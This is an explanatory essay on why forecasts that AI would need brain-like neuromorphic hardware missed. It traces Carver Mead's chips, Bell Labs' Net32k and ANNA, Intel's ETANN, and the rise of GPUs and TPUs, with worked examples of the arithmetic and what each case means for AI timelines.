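# Why forecasts of brain-like AI hardware missed, and what that means for AI timelines

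## Neuromorphic chips, matrix chips and three claims about the brain

Neuromorphic computing is the design of computer chips whose circuits copy features of the nervous system. A typical chip contains electronic neurons that signal one another with brief pulses, and keeps its memory beside them instead of in a separate block. Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, built his first chips of this kind in the mid-1980s and gave the field its name. Since then, engineers, neuroscientists and forecasters have repeatedly predicted that machine intelligence would need such hardware, or would soon run on it.

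AI advanced on other machines, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Both are matrix hardware, meaning processors that run AI fast because they multiply large grids of numbers quickly. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) reports that training one of the largest models usually takes tens of thousands of GPUs running for months. The old predictions still matter for AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Someone who thinks intelligence requires brain-like chips will expect human-level AI later than someone who thinks GPUs are enough, even if they agree about what the latest models can do.

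### Neurons, spikes and layers

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from some neurons and sends signals to others through junctions called synapses. Incoming signals shift the voltage across the cell's membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief all-or-nothing pulse that travels to its synapses with other cells. Synapses differ in how strongly they pass signals on, and much of learning consists of changes in that strength.

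Most artificial neural networks keep the connection strengths and drop the pulses. Each unit simply holds a number. Schuman, Potok and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Neuromorphic Computing and Neural Networks in Hardware*, give the standard formula for a unit *j*:

*y*ⱼ = *f*(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the value of input *i*, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight (the strength of the connection from *i* to *j*), and *f* is a simple function of the total. A common choice of *f* turns negative totals into zero and leaves other totals unchanged.

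Take a layer with three inputs, whose values are 2, 0 and 1, and two outputs, A and B. Let A's weights be 3, 5 and 4, and B's weights 1, 4 and 3. Then:

A = (3 × 2) + (5 × 0) + (4 × 1) = 10

B = (1 × 2) + (4 × 0) + (3 × 1) = 5

The six weights form a matrix of two rows and three columns, and the whole calculation is that matrix multiplied by the list of inputs. Real layers can have thousands of rows and columns, and a network can have tens to thousands of layers, but the arithmetic is the same. Matrix multiplication also makes up most of the computation in training, where the standard method, backpropagation, works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it.

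A spiking neural network does the calculation with pulses spread over time. In the simplest version, the integrate-and-fire neuron, the circuit keeps a running total. At each time step it adds the weights of the inputs that have just spiked and compares the total with a threshold. If the total is high enough, the neuron fires and the total drops. In this example, the inputs 2, 0 and 1 now stand for the number of spikes each input sends over four time steps. The threshold is 5, and the total drops by 5 whenever a neuron fires.

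| Time step | Input that spikes | A's running total | B's running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | third | 7: fires, leaving 2 | 4 |
| 3 | first | 5: fires, leaving 0 | 5: fires, leaving 0 |
| 4 | none | 0 | 0 |

A fires twice and B once. If each output spike is worth 5, the answers are again 10 and 5. A spike is either present or absent, so the neuron either adds a weight or does nothing, and the circuit never has to multiply. The second input doesn't spike, so it requires no additions.

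Replacing multiplications with additions can save energy on arithmetic. On a recent chip, according to Lemieux and Overton, an 8-bit multiplication takes 70 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) and an 8-bit addition takes 7. But the chip also has to fetch the weights, and a spiking chip fetches a weight again every time the input spikes. In the example it makes six fetches, while an ordinary circuit that skips zeros would make four.

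Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, modelled this trade-off by comparing each spiking network with an ordinary one of matching precision. A neuron with five time steps can send between zero and five spikes, and a three-bit number can represent those six levels. Under typical neuromorphic conditions, the five-step network used less energy only when neurons spiked in fewer than 5.7% of time steps. This is under 0.3 spikes per neuron over the whole calculation, so most neurons must never spike. *Sustainable AI* (2025) gives a similar break-even point, about 0.4 spikes per synapse, for a network with the layout of AlexNet, a well-known image recogniser.

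### The cost of moving data

Nearly all computers follow the von Neumann architecture, which the mathematician John von Neumann described in 1945. A processor carries out operations, and a separate memory holds both the data and the instructions. For each instruction, the processor fetches the instruction and the data it needs, carries out the operation and sends the result back to memory. All of this traffic passes through the link between the two parts, which can limit the computer's speed, so engineers call it the von Neumann bottleneck.

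Moving data over the link uses energy as well as time. According to Lemieux and Overton's figures for chips made with 7-nanometre technology, reading 64 bits from the fast memory next to a GPU takes 350,000 femtojoules. Sixty-four bits hold eight 8-bit weights, so fetching each weight takes about 44,000 femtojoules. Multiplying it by an input and adding the product to a 32-bit total takes about 100. Reading the same weight from a small memory on the processor itself takes around 940, which is more than the arithmetic takes but nearly fifty times less than fetching it from off the chip.

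Better manufacturing has not fixed this, because it has reduced the energy needed for arithmetic faster than the energy needed to move data. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) estimates that accessing main memory used 325 to 650 times as much energy as an operation with older 45-nanometre chips, and about 990 times as much at 7 nanometres.

Chip designers can reduce how much data moves between memory and arithmetic units in two ways. One is to put the memory where the arithmetic happens, which is the approach neuromorphic engineers chose. The brain does this too, since a synapse both stores a connection strength and applies it. The other is to keep the memory separate but use each weight on many inputs every time it is fetched, as matrix hardware does.

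### Carver Mead's case

Mead knew digital chips well, having already helped to develop very-large-scale integration, the design method behind complex microprocessors. His argument in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990) begins with energy. A microprocessor of the time did about 10 million operations a second on one watt, so each operation used about 10⁻⁷ joules. He estimated that the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each of which receives about ten pulses a second. Counting each pulse received as one operation gives 10¹⁶ operations a second. The brain does this on a few watts, so each operation uses roughly 10⁻¹⁶ joules.

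By this estimate, the brain was a billion times more efficient than the digital chips of 1990. Mead assumed digital technology could improve another hundredfold before reaching physical limits, which would still leave the brain 10 million times more efficient. A digital machine at that limit would need 10 megawatts to process information as fast as one human brain.

Mead attributed the gap to how engineers used transistors, not to anything special about living tissue, because switching a single transistor already took about a million times less energy than a full digital operation. He traced a factor of about 100 to wiring, since most of the energy goes into charging the wires between transistors. The remaining factor of 10,000 arose because a digital chip switches about 10,000 transistors to do one operation. Engineers could reduce the wiring losses by keeping data local, even on digital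 chips. To reduce the number of transistors per operation, Mead wanted to use the physical behavior of transistors to compute directly.

The layer above illustrates what Mead meant. Each transistor can store one weight as an electric charge and receive one input as a voltage. The current through it is then approximately the product of the two. If three such currents flow into one wire, they add up, because charge cannot disappear. Six transistors and two wires would do the layer's arithmetic, whereas a digital chip needs thousands of transistors to multiply two numbers. Mead also noticed that, at unusually low voltages, the current through a transistor rises exponentially with the voltage that controls it, and that currents through nerve membranes follow a very similar curve.

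His group built working examples. Misha Mahowald designed a silicon retina in which resistors joined each light sensor to its six neighbours, so that the voltage at each point settled at a weighted average of the light nearby. Each point then output the difference between its own light and that average, which brought out edges and muted areas of uniform brightness. Other chips modelled the cochlea of the inner ear and split sound into its component features. Mead estimated that such chips used 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation, one ten-thousandth as much as digital designs but 100,000 times as much as the brain. Because no two transistors are exactly alike, the retina produced a random pattern even under perfectly uniform light. A later version used ultraviolet light to adjust the stored charges until the pixels gave matching outputs.

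Mead's estimate that the brain has a billionfold advantage is uncertain. Schuman and colleagues put the brain's power use at about 20 watts, which by Mead's method reduces the advantage to around 50 million. The number of operations is even less certain. *Neuromorphic Computing* (Jung, Kalcher and colleagues, 2023) gives 10¹⁸ a second, a hundred times Mead's figure, and it is not obvious that a pulse at a synapse and a step in a microprocessor are the same kind of operation.

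Mead's limit for digital chips, about 10⁹ operations per joule, fared much worse. Jung and colleagues list Nvidia's A100 GPU at 19.5 trillion high-precision operations a second on at most 400 watts, which is about 5 × 10¹⁰ per joule, or fifty times Mead's limit. Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* estimates that standard silicon chips could eventually reach about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. They would then be about 35 times less efficient than Mead's figure for the brain, whereas he expected a gap of 10 million times. Whatever the true gap was in 1990, he badly underestimated how much of it ordinary chips could close.

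The chips were also hard to work with, and Mead left them for other research. "It was harder than I thought going in," he told MIT Technology Review's *Thinking in Silicon* (2013), adding that a fly's brain still did things engineers could not reproduce. In *Neuromorphic Engineering* (2022), Mead recalled that the first issue of the journal *Neural Computation*, in 1989, had carried papers from two camps. One trained networks by backpropagation on general-purpose computers, and the other built low-power analog chips for sensing. Cheaper computing made backpropagation central to the industry, while the analog approach had "only recently seen commercial development". He estimated that an analog chip could run a trained network on 10,000 times less power than a digital one, but he conceded that engineers had tried this only at small scale and that it could take a lot of development.

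### Necessity, efficiency and quantity

People who argue about brain-like hardware tend to slide between three claims, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

The necessity claim is that no machine will reach general intelligence without brain-like hardware. Jung and colleagues make a milder version of this claim, writing that the differences between standard computers and the brain may limit how human-like such machines can become. In MIT Technology Review's article, the neuroscientist Henry Markram set a far more demanding standard, saying that capturing what a real brain can do would require copying synapses down to the molecular scale. That would rule out most neuromorphic chips as well as GPUs.

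The efficiency claim is that brain-like hardware will do the same work for much less energy or money. Mead was mostly making this claim, since a machine that needs 10 megawatts is expensive but not impossible. It is also the mainstream view among the people who build the chips. Schuman and colleagues reviewed more than 3,000 papers and found that early authors mostly wanted parallelism and speed, while low power later became by far the most common motive. They add that most researchers do not expect neuromorphic systems to replace conventional ones. In *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025) say that engineers could reach the same savings without looking at biology, but they think evolution's solutions offer a quicker route.

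The quantity claim is that AI will match people when computers reach some amount of computation estimated from biology. It concerns the amount of hardware intelligence needs, not the kind. Mead's figure of 10¹⁶ operations a second is an example of such an estimate, although he used it to make a point about energy rather than to forecast a date.

A person can hold any one of the three claims without the other two. A neuroscientist might believe that only spiking circuits can think, expect them to use as much power as GPUs, and doubt that counting operations can predict when such circuits will succeed. A chip designer might promise to run a network on a hundredth of the energy a GPU uses, accept that the GPU can run it too, and have no opinion on how much computation a mind takes. A forecaster might expect human-level AI once computers pass 10¹⁶ operations a second, on whatever chips are cheapest,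 and see no benefit in imitating neurons.

A forecast has missed only if it stated an outcome, attached a date or condition to it, and turned out wrong. Mead's limit on digital chips qualifies. He said that no device technology then known would cut the energy of a digital operation by more than about a factor of a hundred, and silicon transistors went well past that. MIT Technology Review's remark that neuromorphic chips "may be the missing piece" for self-driving cars does not qualify, because no later event could contradict it. Kudithipudi and colleagues expected neuromorphic systems with more than 10 billion neurons by 2026, which can be checked. They also wrote that the field was on the cusp of its own "AlexNet moment", a breakthrough like the one that launched deep learning in 2012, but they gave no date, so that prediction can't be shown to have missed.

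## Bell Labs' neural-network chips, 1986 to 1996

While Mead's group was modelling the retina, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories in Holmdel, New Jersey, were building chips to run artificial neural networks. Their circuits had no spikes, but they shared two of Mead's ideas, keeping the weights next to the arithmetic and adding numbers by letting currents flow together. Yann LeCun, who joined the group in 1988 and later became Facebook's chief AI scientist, described these chips in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019). The group could run its neural network for reading handwritten digits on ordinary processors as well as on its own chips, so this is a rare case where we can separate the value of the hardware from the value of the algorithm.

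The group thought ordinary computers were badly suited to the job. *Microelectronic Implementations of Connectionist Neural Networks* (Mackie, Graf and colleagues, 1988) pointed out that the processor in a conventional machine is busy almost all the time but works on only two pieces of data at once, while megabytes of memory sit idle. The group wanted to scatter many simple processors among the stored data instead. Its 1987 report, quoted in Law's *Bell Labs and the 'neural' network, 1986–1996*, went further, saying that speech recognition and computer vision still seemed "beyond our computational abilities" even if engineers pushed conventional computers to their extremes. A Bell Labs abstract, *Hardware Implementations of Neural Network Models* (1989), states that "special-purpose hardware must be built" to get the full benefit of neural networks, because simulations on standard computers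 were too slow for most uses. This is close to the necessity claim, but the group meant chips suited to neural networks, not faithful copies of the brain.

### From fixed resistors to Net32k

A grid of resistors can compute a layer's weighted sums much as Mead's transistors do. Each weight is the conductance of one resistor, or how easily that resistor lets current through. Conductances can't be negative, so negative weights need separate rows.

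In 1986 the group made a 12×12 resistor array that measured 6 by 6 microns, drawing the pattern with an electron beam. According to LeCun, the researchers soon found that they could not change the weights after making the chip. They also found that the array needed amplifiers, signal converters and input and output circuits, which cancelled out the benefit of such tiny resistors.

The next chip had 54 neurons and replaced the fixed resistors with programmable connections. Two memory cells at each connection set its weight to positive, negative or zero, making it add current to the output wire, remove current or do nothing. Mackie and colleagues report that the chip held 2,916 connections and could compare a 7×7-pixel patch of an image with 49 stored patterns in under a microsecond. The group attached it to a minicomputer and used it every day to pick out features of handwritten digits. The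 chip made this step more than 1,000 times faster.

Analog arithmetic caused problems, though. The researchers also tried to use the chip as an associative memory, a network that recovers a stored pattern from a damaged copy. The memory worked badly because the transistors that removed current were six times as strong as the ones that added it.

In the late 1980s LeCun developed the first convolutional network, which slides a small grid of weights across an image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. A pen stroke looks much the same wherever it appears, so one grid of weights can detect it anywhere. The group designed its next chip, Net32k, to slide these grids across images quickly. When a 16×16 window moves by one pixel, only 16 of its 256 pixels are new, and Net32k kept the other 240 on the chip.

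*Reconfigurable Neural Net Chip with 32K Connections* (Graf, Janow and colleagues) describes a chip with 256 neurons of 128 connections each, or 32,768 connections in total. In the basic setting, every weight was either +1 or −1. The chip evaluated all the connections every 100 nanoseconds, or about 320 billion a second. Users who needed finer weights could join four neurons together and scale their outputs by 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛. This gave four-bit weights but left a quarter as many neurons. The analog sums were accurate to about 5%, so a neuron set to fire at a total of 100 might fire at 95.

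Net32k was also efficient. An earlier abstract, *Analog CMOS Neural Network with 32k Connections and a Programmable Architecture* (1990), reports over 100 billion connections a second on less than 800 milliwatts. That is under 8 × 10⁻¹² joules per connection, slightly less than the 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation that Mead estimated for his own chips, although Net32k's operations were only one-bit multiplications.

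### How ANNA computed

ANNA, which the group built at almost the same time, had fewer connections but more precise ones. It had 64 neurons with 64 weights each. Sackinger, Boser and Jackel, in *A Neurocomputer Board Based on the ANNA Neural Network Chip*, explain how it worked:

1. The chip stored each weight as an electric charge on a capacitor, with six bits of precision (64 levels). Charge leaks away, so two converters regularly rewrote the weights from a digital copy.
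2. Each input arrived as a three-bit digital number, which has eight possible levels.
3. A circuit at each connection produced a current proportional to the weight times the input.
4. The currents from all of a neuron's connections flowed into one wire and added up.
5. Another converter turned the total back into a three-bit number. Totals beyond its range came out as the highest or lowest level.

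In the earlier layer example, the currents for output A would add up to 10 units. If the converter's eight levels ran from 0 to 7, the output would be 7, unless the user had scaled the neuron to bring the total within range. The chip's inputs and outputs were all digital, so an ordinary processor could work with them.

The digit-reading network had about 130,000 connections, far more than the 4,096 on the chip. But a convolutional network uses the same weights at many positions, so ANNA could load one set of weights, apply it across the image and then load the next. LeCun reports that the chip could perform 4 billion synaptic operations a second (each a multiplication and an addition) and ran the whole network in about a millisecond. He says this was about 500 times faster than the best workstations, which is the top of the 50-to-500 range in the 1992 paper on this application, which Law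 quotes.

The low precision raised the error rate only slightly. According to Sackinger and colleagues, the network misread 4.9% of digits at full precision and 5.3% on ANNA, and retraining brought the chip's error rate back to 4.9%. But a practical system passes the digits it is unsure about to a person, and ANNA had to pass on more of them. To keep errors down to 1%, the full-precision version had to reject 9.1% of digits, while ANNA had to reject 13.5%, or 11.5% after retraining.

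### Why Bell Labs went back to software

Net32k and ANNA both came close to commercial use for reading addresses on envelopes and amounts on bank cheques. LeCun writes that they were eventually replaced by software running on digital signal processors (DSPs), which are mass-produced chips designed for fast arithmetic on streams of numbers. He concludes that the performance of the whole system matters considerably more than raw speed, and that exotic manufacturing methods and chip designs are hard to bring to market.

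ANNA and Net32k ran far below their peak speeds in complete systems, according to the original papers. Running 130,000 connections in a millisecond is 130 million a second, about 3% of ANNA's peak. On the circuit board that Sackinger and colleagues built, ANNA managed between 30 million and 400 million connections a second, depending on the task. They blamed the rate at which the board could supply data and instructions. The DSP on the same board managed about 3 million connections a second without ANNA, so ANNA was 10 to 100 times faster in practice. Net32k's link to its host computer kept it below 10% of its maximum throughput. Keeping weights beside the arithmetic circuits had removed only part of the data movement, since images still had to come in from outside and results had to go back.

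Reading an envelope also involves more than running a neural network. The system has to find the ZIP code, separate the digits and scale them to a standard size. If the network takes up a fraction *f* of the total time and a chip runs it *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose the network takes 90% of a job's running time. A chip that runs the network 50 times faster makes the whole job about 8.5 times faster, and a chip that runs it 500 times faster makes the job 9.8 times faster. The second chip runs the network ten times as fast as the first, but a customer would see the whole job run only about 16% faster.

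Even so, the chips were useful when they were new. Net32k's board could scan an image with 32 filters in one second, while a workstation needed around 30 minutes. Sackinger and colleagues also ran a network with about 2 million connections that separated and recognised the digits of a ZIP code together. At 3 million connections a second, the DSP alone would have needed about two-thirds of a second for each ZIP code. The team expected that fixing the data bottleneck with a dedicated controller would make the board up to ten times faster. But that meant designing more special hardware while ordinary processors were already improving.

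Mackie and colleagues had warned that putting an algorithm into custom silicon to gain speed "can only be done once", and that later gains would depend on progress in mainstream chips. If a special chip starts *S* times faster than ordinary chips, and ordinary chips double in speed every *T* years, its lead lasts for *T* × log₂ *S* years. With a doubling every 18 months, a tenfold lead lasts about five years and a hundredfold lead about ten. Designers can renew the lead by rebuilding their chip with newer manufacturing technology, but they have to pay for each redesign, probably from much smaller sales than mainstream chipmakers have.

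Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), mass-produced digital chips whose circuits users can reconfigure after buying them, could soon run convolutional networks as fast as ANNA. LeCun says this took only two years, but the paper he cites is from 1996, about five years after ANNA. These FPGAs used unconventional number formats, so digital chips could also save work by giving up standard arithmetic. By 2010 LeCun's laboratory at New York University had an FPGA system called NeuFlow that did about 150 billion operations a second on 10 watts. If one synaptic operation counts as two ordinary ones, this was almost 19 times ANNA's peak speed.

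The evidence that exotic technology was the problem is weaker. Only the 1986 resistor array needed unusual manufacturing. Net32k and ANNA both used CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips, so only their analog design was exotic. LeCun was also recalling these events almost thirty years later, and he doesn't give the costs or explain how the decision was made. Graf, who worked on Net32k, was more positive in the 1990s. He described using it to find address blocks, clean up scanned documents and locate the important parts of cheques, and judged that it compared favorably with conventional circuits.

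### Intel's ETANN

Intel had far more experience selling chips than Bell Labs, but its neural-network chip still found few uses. The idea for the chip came partly from Mead. According to the Computer History Museum, two Intel employees visited the California Institute of Technology to recruit students in the winter of 1987–88 and ended up talking with him about neural networks. One of them, Bruce McCormick, left with many ideas for testing such networks with flash memory, which stores data as trapped charge and keeps it when the power is off. In 1989 Intel announced the Electrically Trainable Analog Neural Network, or ETANN, with 64 analog neurons and 10,240 synapses. It came with a training system that customers could connect to an ordinary PC.

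Kidder and Seligson (1993), in *Fast Recognition of Noisy Digits*, put ETANN to useful work reading noisy images of machine-written digits, with an error rate of 0.9% after rejecting 3.7% of them. They trained the network in software and copied the weights to the chip, but then had to adjust them because the chip did not behave exactly like the simulation. A company selling thousands of analog chips might have to repeat this adjustment for each one, whereas a program gives the same results on every digital processor of a given type. This problem is better evidence for LeCun's point about exotic designs than anything in the Bell Labs papers.

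ETANN also lacked an obvious customer. The columnist John C. Dvorak visited its developers for *PC Magazine* and heard that "Nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing". The Chip Letter's *John C. Dvorak on Intel's First Neural Network Chip* reprints the line. The Computer History Museum mentions an attempt to use the chip to guide missiles, but says neural networks had almost no practical applications at the time.

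### The network outlived the chips

The weaknesses of neural networks can't explain why Bell Labs' chips failed, because the method was good enough to sell. LeCun reports that by the late 1990s his group's convolutional network was reading between 10% and 20% of all bank cheques in the United States. Neural networks did still rely on people to read some handwriting. Law quotes a Bell Labs researcher who said in 1993 that the group's system could read about three-quarters of handwritten ZIP codes and sent the rest to people. The method's success on ordinary processors also counts against the group's 1987 claim that computer vision was beyond conventional machines, although reading digits is only a small part of vision.

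Slow hardware did hold neural networks back by making them slow to train. LeCun recalls that a typical research workstation performed about 10 million arithmetic operations a second, so training even a simple convolutional network to read handwriting could take weeks. He lists this among the reasons most researchers lost interest in neural networks in the mid-1990s, along with the shortage of large datasets and good software. ANNA did little to help, because it sped up trained networks, while the training itself ran on other processors.

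In 2019, LeCun was still calling for chips designed for deep learning. But he attributed the success of GPUs to their wide availability, their well-supported software, and the fact that researchers could program them for many kinds of network. The Bell Labs chips had mostly lacked these qualities.

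## GPUs and TPUs: how matrix hardware came to run AI

Engineers designed graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw video games. Drawing a frame means repeating one short calculation for a million or more pixels, so a GPU has many simple arithmetic units working in parallel. A layer of a neural network also repeats one short calculation, a multiplication and an addition, millions of times. But extra arithmetic units sit idle if the memory can't supply them with numbers fast enough, which kept the Bell Labs boards far below their peak speeds. GPUs and TPUs reduced this delay by using each weight many times each time they fetched it.

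### Arithmetic intensity and batching

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. To process one example, such as an image, the processor uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, or about 33.6 million operations. If each weight takes up 16 bits (two bytes), the weights fill about 33.6 MB. The processor therefore does one operation for every byte it fetches, a ratio engineers call arithmetic intensity.

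If the processor runs a batch of 512 examples through the layer together, each weight it fetches multiplies 512 numbers instead of one. The work rises to about 17 billion operations, but the weights still fill 33.5 MB, so the arithmetic intensity rises to 512 operations per byte. Reading the examples and writing the results adds about 8.4 MB of traffic, so the actual intensity is about 410.

Two limits apply to the layer's speed, and the lower one decides it:

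speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Memory bandwidth is how many bytes memory can deliver each second. A chip that can do 100 trillion operations a second, with memory that delivers 1 trillion bytes a second, runs this layer at 1% of its peak speed when it processes one example at a time. It can get close to peak speed with a batch of 100.

Batching saves energy too. By Lemieux and Overton's figures, fetching an 8-bit weight from off the chip takes 44,000 femtojoules. Sharing that fetch across 512 examples reduces the energy to 86 femtojoules per use, slightly less than the arithmetic takes.

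### Training on graphics cards

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained networks on Nvidia's GeForce GTX 280, a graphics card with 240 small processing cores. Their main difficulty was getting data onto the card. Multiplying two 1,000×1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, most of it spent copying data between the computer's main memory and the card's. So they kept all the weights on the card throughout training, copied examples to it in large groups, and processed them in batches of 192.

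Their networks learned one layer at a time from unlabelled images, without backpropagation, but most of the work still consisted of multiplying matrices. They compared the card with a two-core processor running a well-optimised matrix library:

| Size of layer | Processor, time per million examples | GPU, time per million examples | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 497 seconds | 39 seconds | 12.9 |
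| 1,024 × 4,096 | 2,987 seconds | 184 seconds | 16.2 |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 93,586 seconds | 1,376 seconds | 68.0 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 125,381 seconds | 1,726 seconds | 72.6 |

The GPU's speedup was greatest on large matrices, which gave it plenty of other calculations to do while data arrived from memory. On a network that used many small matrices, it was only about ten times faster. The GPU cut training time for a four-layer network with about 100 million weights from several weeks to around a day. The earlier networks of this kind that Raina and colleagues listed had fewer than 4 million weights.

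In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a member of Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory at the University of Toronto, used GPUs to train AlexNet, a large convolutional network. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia gaming cards with 3 GB of memory each. The network learned from about 1.3 million labelled photographs to sort images into 1,000 categories. LeCun reports that it cut the error rate in the ImageNet competition from 25% to 16%. An answer counted as wrong if the correct category was not among the network's top five guesses. Other groups had already run convolutional networks on GPUs, but Krizhevsky's program could handle much larger and deeper ones. His team also released its code, and within two years almost everyone in computer vision had switched to convolutional networks.

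Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave hardware most of the credit for deep learning's rise. In MIT Technology Review's *The next AI explosion will be defined by the chips we build* (2019), he pointed out that many of the algorithms dated from the 1980s and the use of large labelled datasets from the early 2000s, yet deep learning only took off once researchers had GPUs. Dally had an obvious commercial interest in this account. LeCun's list is longer: better methods, larger datasets, cheap GPUs and open-source software. AlexNet combined all four, so its success doesn't show how much each contributed. But Raina's measurements show that GPUs made networks of this size practical to train, since researchers can run many more experiments when each takes a day instead of several weeks.

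### Why backpropagation suits matrix hardware

Backpropagation also consists mostly of matrix multiplication. In the small layer from earlier, A's weights are 3, 5 and 4, B's are 1, 4 and 3, and the inputs 2, 0 and 1 give outputs of 10 and 5. If the network's error would rise by 1 for each unit added to A's output and fall by 2 for each unit added to B's, the error signals for the two outputs are 1 and −2.

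Backpropagation calculates how each weight affected the error by multiplying the weight's input by its output's signal. This gives 2, 0 and 1 for A's weights and −4, 0 and −2 for B's. Training then moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction.

The layer before this one needs error signals too. Backpropagation gets them by sending A's and B's signals back through the same weights:

first input: (3 × 1) + (1 × −2) = 1

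second input: (5 × 1) + (4 × −2) = −3

third input: (4 × 1) + (3 × −2) = −2

For a batch, let *W* be the matrix of a layer's weights, *X* the matrix whose columns are the examples, and *D* the matrix of error signals for the layer's outputs. The layer's sums are *WX*, the signals for the previous layer are *W*ᵀ*D*, and the weight adjustments come from *DX*ᵀ (ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns). All three are matrix multiplications that take the same number of operations, so training on an example takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the network on it. The weights stay fixed until the whole batch has gone through, so the processor can use every weight it fetches on all the examples.

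A computer with a separate memory can calculate *W*ᵀ*D* by reading the weights in a different order, but a chip with a physical circuit at each connection needs some way to send signals backwards through those circuits.

Backpropagation also needs outputs that change smoothly, so that a small change in a weight changes the error only slightly. A spiking neuron either fires or doesn't, so most small changes have no effect, and a few flip the output. Early researchers used all-or-nothing units because multiplication was too slow for continuous ones. According to LeCun, continuous units became practical only when workstations approached a million multiplications and additions a second. In 2019 he judged that no learning method for spiking networks had come close to the accuracy of backpropagation with continuous values.

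Number formats mattered too. GPUs already used floating-point numbers, which store digits and scale separately and so can represent both large totals and tiny corrections. ANNA's weights had only 64 levels, so a correction much smaller than one level would have disappeared.

### What the software added

Because backpropagation follows fixed rules, software can do it automatically. In frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, a researcher writes only the code that computes the network's output. The framework records the operations and works backwards through them to find the adjustments, while optimised libraries handle the matrix multiplications. LeCun traces this approach to a simulator that he and Léon Bottou began in 1987, before most researchers had computers fast enough to benefit from it.

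With these tools, people could design networks without knowing how to program a GPU. Google's engineers wrote the networks behind services such as search and translation in 100 to 1,500 lines of TensorFlow each. The framework could also translate the same program for different processors, so engineers didn't have to rewrite everything when their company built a new chip. The Bell Labs group had no such way to run existing programs on its own chips.

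### Google's first TPU

Google considered putting special AI chips in its data centres as early as 2006 but decided that it could run the few suitable programs on spare capacity, essentially for free. In 2013 it projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its data centres would have to double their computing capacity. It then designed, built and installed the first tensor processing unit in 15 months. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip, which ran networks that Google had already trained on GPUs.

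At its centre is a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers, or 65,536 in total. On every tick of the chip's clock, each one can multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the product to a running total. The clock ticks 700 million times a second, so the peak speed is:

65,536 × 2 × 700,000,000 ≈ 92 trillion operations a second

If each multiplier had to read its inputs from the chip's large memory on every tick, the reading would use far more power than the arithmetic. The TPU avoids most of these reads with a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that pass numbers to their neighbours on each tick. Computer scientists proposed such arrays in the late 1970s, but *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) calls the TPU the first commercially successful processor based on one.

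The small layer above would need a grid of three rows, one for each input, and two columns, one for each output:

1. The chip loads the weights into the cells. Column A holds 3, 5 and 4 from top to bottom, and column B holds 1, 4 and 3.
2. The inputs 2, 0 and 1 enter from the left, each in its own row. Each row starts one step after the row above it.
3. Each cell multiplies the arriving input by its weight and adds the total from the cell above. It then passes the new total down and the input to the right.

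| Step | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 3 = 6 | |
| 2 | 6 + (0 × 5) = 6 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| 3 | 6 + (1 × 4) = 10, finished | 2 + (0 × 4) = 2 |
| 4 | | 2 + (1 × 3) = 5, finished |

The answers are 10 and 5 again. The chip read each input from memory once but used it in both columns, and the real TPU can use each input in 256 columns. With only one example, each cell is busy for one step out of four. But each new example can enter one step after the previous one, so a hundred examples take 103 steps and keep the cells busy about 97% of the time.

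Loading the weights takes time too. The first TPU had 65,536 multipliers, but its external memory delivered only 34 billion bytes a second, or about 49 one-byte weights per tick. To keep all the multipliers busy, the chip had to use each weight on about 1,350 examples. Jouppi and colleagues report this as 1,350 operations per byte, which is correct only if a multiplication and its addition count as one operation, though their peak of 92 trillion operations a second counts them as two.

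Google could not make users wait while the chip collected 1,350 requests. One of its most common networks had to answer within 7 milliseconds, which limited the batch to 200. At 200 multiplications and additions per byte read from memory, the chip could perform at most 13.6 trillion operations a second. It reached 12.3 trillion, about 13% of its peak. A convolutional network, which also reuses each weight across an image, reached 86 trillion.

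The 7-millisecond limit reduced the competing processors' throughput more because they had to use batches of just 16 for the same network. The TPU answered about 17 times as many requests as the GPU and 41 times as many as the CPU. Across Google's actual mix of work, the TPU was about 15 times as fast as one of the two processors on an Nvidia K80 card and 29 times as fast as an Intel CPU. Google was testing its own chip and ran the K80 with its fastest clock setting turned off, so a different comparison might have given a smaller lead.

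The team also modelled changes to the TPU and found that quadrupling the memory bandwidth would have tripled its average speed, while a 512×512 grid would have made it slightly slower. One of Google's networks used a 600×600 matrix, which the original grid processed in nine pieces, taking 18 microseconds. The larger grid would have needed only four pieces, but each would have taken four times as long to load, bringing the total to 32 microseconds.

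### One multiplier, many synapses

The first TPU had only twice as many multipliers as Net32k had connections, but it ran networks with between 5 million and 100 million weights. It time-shared its multipliers, computing with one set of weights and then loading the next. ANNA had done the same on a smaller scale.

Time-sharing works because transistors are much faster than neurons. Mead estimated that a synapse receives about ten pulses per second, while one TPU multiplier can do 700 million multiplications per second. If one multiplication can stand in for one pulse, a single multiplier can do the work of 70 million synapses. The computer still has to store a weight for each of those synapses, but a memory cell takes up far less silicon than a multiplier.

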